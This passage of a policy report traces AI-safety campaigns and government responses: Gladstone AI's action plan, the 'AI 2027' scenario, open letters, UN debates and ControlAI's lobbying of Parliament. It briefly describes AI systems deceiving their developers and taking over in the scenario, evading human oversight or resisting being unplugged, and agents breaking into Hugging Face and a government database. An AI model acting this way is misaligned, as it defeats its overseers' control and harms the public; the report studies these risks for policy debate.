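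The conversations produced anecdotes but few statistics. One employee of a well-known AI company thought that openly releasing a particular future model would be "horribly bad" because people could use its persuasive abilities to manipulate elections. The authors also asked experts at these companies how likely an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" was in 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan reported for CNN in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the authors called the estimates informal and probably biased.

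The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shared most of Gladstone AI's worries, made the most detailed criticism of this evidence in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). The action plan quoted three people on whether companies could keep control of their own systems, and a sceptic could assume that these were the three most worried of the 200 contacts. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage thought their company was unprepared. This objection is strong, because even though the contacts were not chosen at random, a simple count would have shown whether the alarming accounts were typical of them. He also pointed out that an election result might count as a "global and irreversible" effect.

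### A regulator, a ceiling and criminal penalties

The plan has five parts. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, impose temporary safety rules on developers and tighten controls on the chip supply. It would also train officials and prepare for emergencies, and it would fund safety research. Congress would then create a permanent regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license AI development and deployment. Finally, the United States would seek a treaty, an international agency to verify compliance, and joint supply controls with its allies.

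The regulator would set two limits on computing power. Companies would need permission to train a model above the lower limit, and training above the higher limit would be illegal. The regulator could raise the higher limit as evidence of safety accumulated, so the proposal was closer to a conditional pause than a ban. TIME reported that the action plan also called on the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), possibly with prison terms. In an emergency, officials could suspend licences or halt all development, and companies could sue afterwards for their losses if the order proved unjustified.

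To show how a regulator might choose the limits, Harris and colleagues used an "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to match the best current model from scratch. Their example aimed for 18 months to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. By one estimate, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so matching it in that time would take 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is about 1,100 H100 chips at a typical training rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ each, or 440 at the faster, lower-precision rate used above for the treaty limits. A regulator who wanted 18 months' warning would have to find any undeclared group of chips this large, and smaller groups as algorithms improved.

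The example put the ceiling at 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the cap in the draft treaties but about half of what GPT-4 had already used. Mowshowitz objected that this would take the industry backwards, and thought 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic ceiling. A member of the Gladstone team replied that the figures only illustrated the method, because any specific number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but predicted that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway.

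### The official response

The first page of the plan carries a disclaimer that the authors' views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. An official repeated this to Egan while confirming that the government had commissioned the plan. The White House responded to the plan by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI and urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.

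Outside experts disagreed about the danger but mostly doubted that the government would adopt the report's recommendations. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the compute ceiling. US policy at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting, and Allen expected that to continue unless there was an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would simply send open-source developers to Europe.

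Edouard Harris said the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives to that ban. They kept it because users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a published model, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. The action plan admits that some of its recommendations may be flawed and asks specialists to check them.

Mark Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone to start a political action committee, Americans for AI Safety, which launched the day the plan came out. The committee aimed to get AI safety legislation through Congress by the end of 2024. The timing made it easier for critics to read a technical report as part of a campaign, although Jeremie Harris insisted the company was neutral.

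### Looking for the plan in later policy

The plan's influence would be easiest to see in its boldest proposals, because few officials were already considering them. The United States has not created the proposed licensing agency, set the ceiling on training or banned the publication of model weights. In October 2026 the White House still relied on a voluntary safety pledge that it called "morally binding" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

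Some of Gladstone's less radical recommendations resemble later policy. According to CNAS (2025), a think tank on security policy, the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced chips in January 2025, and President Trump later withdrew them in favour of promoting American AI exports. But the US government was already restricting chip sales to China before Gladstone began its study. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 provides for federal testing of the most capable models for national security risks, a section that Bullock (2025) singled out for praise in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. Gladstone had recommended something similar, but so had many others, so the resemblance alone doesn't show who persuaded the government.

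The closest thing to licensing came in 2026, when the White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that officials had no legal authority to block the model and no set threshold for intervening. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Gladstone had proposed a regulator with published rules, but the government sought a similar power without such rules once a model seemed to matter for national security. The intervention fits Allen's prediction about an outside shock better than it fits a delayed response to Gladstone's plan.

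The bureau that commissioned the plan could not have carried out most of it, even if it had agreed with all of it. Only Congress could create the regulator and the criminal penalties, and the Commerce Department runs chip export controls. Gladstone seems to have recognised that it still had to lobby the institutions that could act. In June 2024 it condensed the plan into a guide for Congress, which drew attention to proposed legislation that matched the plan's recommendations (Gladstone AI, 2024).

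### A scenario nobody ordered

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting at OpenAI and resigned in 2024, partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, among the colleagues who joined him to write the scenario.

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates programming and then AI research. China merges its AI companies into a national project and steals one of OpenBrain's models. Late in 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and a small group of executives and officials must decide whether to continue. In one ending, they continue because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In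 the other, they slow down and rebuild the system so that they can follow its reasoning. They keep control, but this leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

"AI 2027" presents both endings as forecasts and recommends neither, so an official who found the story convincing would have found in it no bill to introduce or rule to adopt. Its influence is also harder to trace than that of Gladstone's plan, because it has no list of measures to compare with later decisions.

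### What Vance said

The authors counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's website in the first few weeks. On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published Ross Douthat's podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later the podcast carried his interview with the vice president, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he worried about AI and had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest, though he had not listened to the episode. He did not give the title, but from the context he almost certainly meant "AI 2027".

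Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might carry on and then dominate the technology. The characters in the scenario who choose to keep racing reason in much the same way. Vance had evidently thought about the problem, but he had not come away from the scenario persuaded that a pause was possible.

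Vance's remark is good evidence that the scenario reached the top of government, but very weak evidence that it changed anything there. In Paris that February, before the scenario came out, he had warned that too much regulation would paralyse AI. Two months after the interview, the administration published its Action Plan, which emphasised faster building and more exports. In September 2026 he spoke of "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his tone with the administration's support for deregulation. In that remark he was uneasy about people treating AI as if it were a person, which has little to do with the scenario's argument about losing control.

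### How the forecasts moved

The authors never all agreed on the year in the title. In the scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, but Lifland's median estimate for that milestone was 2030. The team later adopted a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give it up.

| Date of forecast | Source | Forecast |
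|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario | Superhuman coder in March 2027 |
| April 2025 | One of the team's models | Superhuman coder in December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland's median | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder in late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder in mid-2028 |

The December estimate led to headlines about a delayed apocalypse. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in this coverage, including in a Guardian article. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his estimate earlier again, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

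Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in the "AI 2027" scenario. They thought the scenario's section on automated coding in early 2026 had held up well. Its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 had not come true.

Their preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put this at 2 times, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He guessed that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19, and that the gain was doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

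The result depends heavily on the starting point. An experiment by METR had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these figures were too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2, the gain must grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 33 months and moves the date to May 2029. Starting from the 4 times speed-up that Anthropic's employees had estimated for themselves gives a date in late 2027.

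The report also states that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not predict what would happen if governments imposed limits.

### From the scenario to the witness table

The AI Futures Project published its own proposals more than a year after the scenario. It released "AI 2040: Plan A", subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", in July 2026, and tentative ideas for US regulation in August. On 30 September, Kokotajlo presented two recommendations to a Senate subcommittee. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

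He first asked for much more openness from AI companies. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents involving its agents, he said, and had given it six days on the premises. He also wanted the government to redirect computing power away from AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on this research, by the estimates he cited, and he suggested lowering that share to 10%, as an example. Research would then have a fifth of the computing power it has now. If a company's total computing power doubled every year after that, the amount for research would return to its original level in a little over two years, so the rule would delay development without stopping it.

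The senators had called the hearing because of the Hugging Face break-in. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, used the break-in to promote a bill that would make developers liable for damage by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Gladstone had also recommended a liability law, but Hawley justified his by comparing AI with any other faulty product. Several senators supported more public reporting of incidents, which METR's president had also requested. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about whether slowing development would give China the lead. Vance had raised the same objection to slowing down sixteen months earlier.

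The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo again called for openness and a slower pace when he spoke to the council in October, and that representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified there under oath.

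## Open letters and the United Nations

Kokotajlo addressed senators at a subcommittee's invitation. Campaigners without an invitation can publish an open letter, and three appeals come up repeatedly in the debate over superintelligence. In March 2023, the first called on AI companies to stop training stronger models for six months. In September 2025, a campaign that Kokotajlo joined asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, and a month later another appeal called for a prohibition on superintelligence. No government has yet done what any of them asked.

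### The six-month pause of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check.

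When Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later reached 31,810. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

GPT-4 was a poor threshold for the pause. OpenAI had not published the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders could only estimate which training runs the pause would cover.

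No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The most direct official response came in April 2023 from twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act. They found parts of the letter alarmist but shared its main concern, and asked President Biden and the head of the European Commission to convene a summit. Britain hosted an AI summit that November at Bletchley Park, where governments including the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks but did not agree on any limits. The letter may have made such a summit easier to propose, but nobody has shown that it caused one.

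### Red lines by the end of 2026

The next appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, was launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Red lines here are prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

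Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories work for the companies the rules would bind, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. They signed as individuals, but Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, signed as a company.

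The organisers give examples of possible red lines but do not endorse any of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. Some examples would forbid certain uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would forbid certain kinds of system, such as AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, or would forbid developing any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. Most of these rules would leave superintelligence legal. The shutdown rule comes closest to a ban, since it would cover much the same systems as ControlAI's definition of ASI.

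The campaign's headline demand is for governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Its detailed plan is weaker, because the organisers' timetable only has governments starting negotiations by then, through either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers from willing states.

In the campaign's first six months, its organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a closed session on how diplomacy could lead to thresholds that inspectors could measure and enforce. The organisers say the same six dangers came up at every workshop, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. They also list Vice President Vance among leaders who have supported binding international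 guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his warnings against regulation or with his government's position at the UN.

### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This description excludes a system that escapes human control but remains bad at some of those tasks.

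Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The Statement's own website has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's main site has shown 134,015. Neither total is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each page was last updated.

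The two conditions make the prohibition a pause in form, but the signatories do not say who would decide when governments had met them, what share of scientists makes a consensus, or whether public support in one country would be enough. Some of the experiments needed to convince sceptical scientists might also come close to the work that the prohibition forbids, which would make the pause a ban in practice.

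No government has adopted the prohibition. Sanders and Casar have proposed a ban in Congress. In Britain, MPs and peers asked Burnham for one, and the government refused. Both efforts had other sponsors and other causes, so neither is good evidence that the Statement changed an official's mind.

### How the wording moves the polls

Campaigners cite opinion polls to argue that voters are ahead of politicians. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. According to thezvi, 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo.

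The 64% combines people who thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it. These two groups would disagree once a convincing proof appeared. Neither answer quite matches the Statement, which also requires public buy-in. The 5% supported fast, unregulated development, which even many opponents of a ban would reject. The remaining 31% chose neither side, so the poll does not show voters backing a ban by 64 to 5.

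Polls on the 2023 pause give a better test, because several organisations asked about the same idea within weeks.

| Poll of US adults, April 2023 | What people were asked | Support |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, more than 20,000 people | Whether they backed a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", after reading that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for one and feared "profound risks to society and humanity" | 69% |
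| YouGov, other versions | The same idea in different wordings | 58–61% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2,444 people | A more neutral question, with a middle option | 51% |

Support was 18 percentage points lower in the last poll than in the first. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but the questions also differed in ways likely to affect the answers. YouGov's large poll mentioned technology leaders and their fears just before asking for an opinion. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offered a neutral option, which 20% chose, while 25% opposed the pause. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. The polls suggest that the public leaned towards a pause in 2023 and that the size of the majority depended heavily on the question.

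A YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults, conducted for ControlAI in January 2025, shows the same effect within one survey. It found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. Requiring proof sounds like ordinary product safety, but if no developer could provide it, both laws would keep the same systems off the market. People can also favour a limit without caring enough to change their vote over it, so a minister setting priorities will want to know both how many people support a limit and how much they care.

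### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The red-lines organisers hoped to work through two bodies that the General Assembly had created in August 2025, a few weeks before their campaign launched. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, including Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair, and reviews the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Assembly asked it for yearly reports relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but is not supposed to tell governments to ban something.

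Governments discuss the evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next will be in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva session, with more than 60 ministers. The co-chairs' summary, as described in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, repeatedly mentioned human rights, the protection of children and unequal access to AI. For many governments the urgent problem is having too little AI, which a cap on the most powerful systems would not solve.

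IISD reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named red lines as one of four priorities at the session. In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also took up the idea, calling for common safety limits with independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

The phrase "red lines" covers very different proposals, though. Global Partners Digital (2026), an advocacy group, asked the Dialogue for red lines against social scoring, predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance. Governments could adopt all three without slowing work on superintelligence.

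### The Security Council, September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also describes the Security Council meeting of 23 September, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI makes it easier to get knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

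Two heads of AI companies spoke in favour of international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments would have to cooperate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. The first is a red line in the campaign's sense. The others would let development continue under regulation, which is much less restrictive than the Statement's prohibition.

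President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, repeated this to the Council, saying that fast progress was "not a reason to pause" and that each country should make its own laws. Kratsios had already told an AI summit in India in February that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*).

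Trump also proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in US government documents, because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. This is awkward for campaigners because if officials use the word for every AI product, a call to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a call to prohibit chatbots.

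China was more supportive of a UN role. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, and in May he had backed a central UN role as well as the panel and the Dialogue (Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*). But he also accused unnamed major powers of a "quest for digital hegemony" and asked countries to promote open-source AI, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Open-source development is hard to combine with a ban on superintelligence, for the reasons that led Gladstone to propose limits on publishing model weights. Fu did not propose a cap on training. Supporting UN oversight also commits China to little while the United States refuses to accept it.

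The two governments did make limited progress with each other. Before Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, their officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow deal on AI incidents among the month's results. The deal resembles the hotlines that Scher and colleagues proposed as a first step towards their treaty, and it does not restrict what either country may build.

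### The deadline is not being met

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on red lines and are not negotiating them. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it finished within a year, which could be almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

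| What the campaign hoped for | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| States endorse first red lines at the India summit in February | The campaign held a workshop there but reports no endorsement by states |
| The scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines | The panel published a brief on the risks of AI agents in September |
| The Global Dialogue sets out clear red lines in July | Guterres named red lines as a priority; the co-chairs summarised the discussion |
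| The General Assembly invites treaty negotiations, or willing states launch them | Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions |

A resolution on AI is before the General Assembly, but it would not meet the deadline either. Russia drafted it, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. It supports the work of the panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's central role, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). It excludes military uses and opposes the "monopolization" of AI by a few countries and companies (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). A committee approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release, while Sputnik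 reports 42. The final vote is due in December.

China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while the United States and the European Union objected. The vote was on Russia's text and the UN's role, and any of the 57 could have disliked either while still wanting limits on AI. France, for example, is an EU member and had called for an international framework in September.

Even a narrow red line can take a long time to agree on, as the talks on autonomous weapons show. In November, states that had been discussing these weapons for years agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. States have moved faster on rules that required little of them. In 2024, the American and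 Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but their declaration did not provide for inspectors.

The red-lines organisers argue that a determined group of smaller countries can go ahead alone, as some did with the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, since no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most frontier development takes place. But smaller countries have customers that AI companies want. In a message to the Barbados summit, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. A large enough group of countries could pressure developers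 this way, but it would first have to turn the principles into verifiable rules.

### Whether vague letters can still be useful

Critics object that the appeals are too vague to enforce. One sets a GPT-4 threshold without defining it, and another requires a scientific consensus without assigning anyone to measure it. Broad wording also makes it easier to collect signatures. Bannon and Prince Harry can both oppose superintelligence without agreeing on who should inspect a data centre, but a government that wanted to act on their statement would have to settle that question. Signing also commits people to little. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, later that year. Some people who wanted stricter limits were also dissatisfied. Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought six months was far too short.

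The organisers reply partly that the details belong elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute published a paper of policy recommendations three weeks after its 2023 letter. The red-lines campaign suggests a treaty, national regulators with licensing powers, and an international inspection body modelled on the IAEA. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, argued at the launch that governments unable to agree on what they want from AI could at least agree on what it must never do. States often accept a principle before they negotiate the text of an agreement, though this only helps if the negotiations follow.

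They also see a political use for the signatures themselves. The institute says the Statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. An opinion is common knowledge in this sense when people hold it and know that others hold it too. A legislator who privately favours a ban may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but speak up after seeing that Nobel laureates and political opponents have said the same. On this view, a letter can succeed even if no official carries out its demand, because it can widen the range of things politicians feel able to propose.

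Politicians talk about the subject more than they did in 2023, and some now propose bans. But AI has also become far more capable since then, and the break-ins of summer 2026 gave officials a reason to worry that was unrelated to the letters. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Anyone trying to separate the effect of the letters from that of such events would need legislators who can say what changed their minds, and when.

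## How ControlAI's briefings reached the UK Parliament

In January 2026, two members of the House of Lords opened debates on superintelligence by thanking ControlAI for its help. Open letters rarely leave such clear evidence of reaching legislators. With the official record, readers can compare what the campaign had published with what legislators then asked for and how ministers answered.

### A long plan and a short statement

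In October 2024 Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and three co-authors published "A Narrow Path", a three-phase plan. In the first phase, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban superintelligence, AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and they would license the most powerful of the remaining systems. In the second phase, states would set up international institutions to keep the halt in place. Scientists would wait until the third phase to work towards much more powerful AI that people could control.

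Few politicians would put their names to all of that, and ControlAI asks them only to support a short campaign statement, which they can do without wanting a ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed it, wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that supporters recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and back "binding regulations on the most powerful AI".

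The request was easier still for Labour members, because their party had promised much the same thing before ControlAI began its briefings in Parliament. The House of Lords Library, which prepares impartial briefings for peers, gives the history of that promise. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech repeated the pledge that July. In March 2025 a minister said a public consultation would follow. In June the Guardian reported that ministers had put off a short AI bill in favour of a broader one in the next session. By December Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one large bill.

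ControlAI's briefings are mostly private meetings with one legislator at a time. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the group, reported in May 2025 that the team had briefed more than 70 legislators since late 2024. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

In early November 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced that its campaign had 85 supporters in Parliament, and less than a week later it announced 90. It had more than 100 by December and more than 125 by the end of July 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported on the campaign for Fortune. All these figures come from ControlAI, including those that others repeat. For example, the Lords Library described the group as "supported by over 100 parliamentarians" and cited the campaign's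 website for that passage.

Even if all 125 sat at Westminster, they would be fewer than one in ten of its roughly 1,400 members. Just over 70 people signed a stricter request, the September 2026 letter asking the prime minister for an outright ban. The two lists may overlap only partly.

Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, leads the campaign in Parliament. She told Ahmed that success for her would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, and "guardrails". She also wanted global regulation but did not mention a prohibition.

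### Three requests on 8 January

The first debate was a "question for short debate", in which a peer asks what the government is doing, others speak briefly and a minister has to reply. There is no vote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, based his question on a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

The Library's briefing for the debate quoted more of McCallum's speech, in which he said he was choosing his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering" and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". The Library added that experts agreed current AI systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about whether and when later ones might. It then summarised proposals from several outside organisations. ControlAI's call for a ban appeared beside the Ada Lovelace Institute's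 case for mandatory testing and a report on loss of control that the government had commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Peers preparing for the debate could now find the campaign's main demand in an official document, although the Library did not endorse it.

Fairfax said he was grateful for ControlAI's support "in preparing this speech", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. He gave less weight to the risk of hype than McCallum had, and recommended the film "Ex Machina" to illustrate a machine that stops people from unplugging it. He then made three requests, and Lord Leong replied for the government.

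| Fairfax's request | ControlAI's published position | Lord Leong's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction | The campaign statement acknowledges this threat | The government "cannot be sure how AI will develop" |
| Prevent its development in the UK | "A Narrow Path" proposes a ban; the statement asks for binding regulation | Most AI should be regulated "at the point of use" |
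| Champion an international agreement to prohibit it | "A Narrow Path" proposes a treaty | The UK leads international work on testing and standards |

The first request comes from the statement that more than 100 politicians had signed. The other two come from the longer plan and commit a government to far more. Speakers in the debate did not always distinguish the statement from the plan. Lord Goldsmith, whom ControlAI had announced as its 90th supporter, told the minister that numerous parliamentarians had called for a prohibition until people know how to control superintelligence. The campaign statement did not call for a prohibition, though many of them may well have wanted one.

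Leong accepted none of the three requests. He pointed instead to AISI, which had tested more than 30 advanced models, and to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether regulating only the use of AI gave developers "a free pass", Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He personally doubted that one bill could cover everything.

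Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, also cited ControlAI in the debate, saying that "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers" had led her to understand that no technical solution was in sight. She asked the minister for the government's view. Baroness Kidron, by contrast, was mainly worried about British dependence on American technology companies, and Baroness Bennett thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI.

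### A moratorium divides the Lords

Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked an oral question about superintelligence on 26 January. Three days later he opened his own debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me". He argued that countries had agreed treaties in worse times, citing the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

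Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked ControlAI. She was encouraged that this was the Lords' second debate on the subject within a month, which she took as a sign of growing concern. But the same campaign had supported the peers who opened both debates, so the debates are weaker evidence of growing concern than if those peers had acted independently.

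The wording of Foster's speech also most likely came from ControlAI's briefing. She described superintelligence as systems capable of "compromising our national security and upending international stability". ControlAI's definition for the kill-switch amendment, published later, lists the same two dangers in almost the same words. The match is too close to be a coincidence, and Foster had acknowledged the group's help.

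Clement-Jones gave the fullest account of the campaign's programme, listing a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licences for advanced AI. These are close to the measures in the first phase of "A Narrow Path", so the substance of that 2024 plan was by then on the parliamentary record. He also said that another appeal he had signed, the red-lines call at the United Nations, sought to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and public support, but those conditions come from the Future of Life Institute's separate statement. Such confusion, even from a well-informed supporter, makes it hard to tell afterwards which document persuaded people.

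About half of the ten speakers before the minister favoured a moratorium or something close to it. The objections from the others, as Hansard reports them, were of several kinds:

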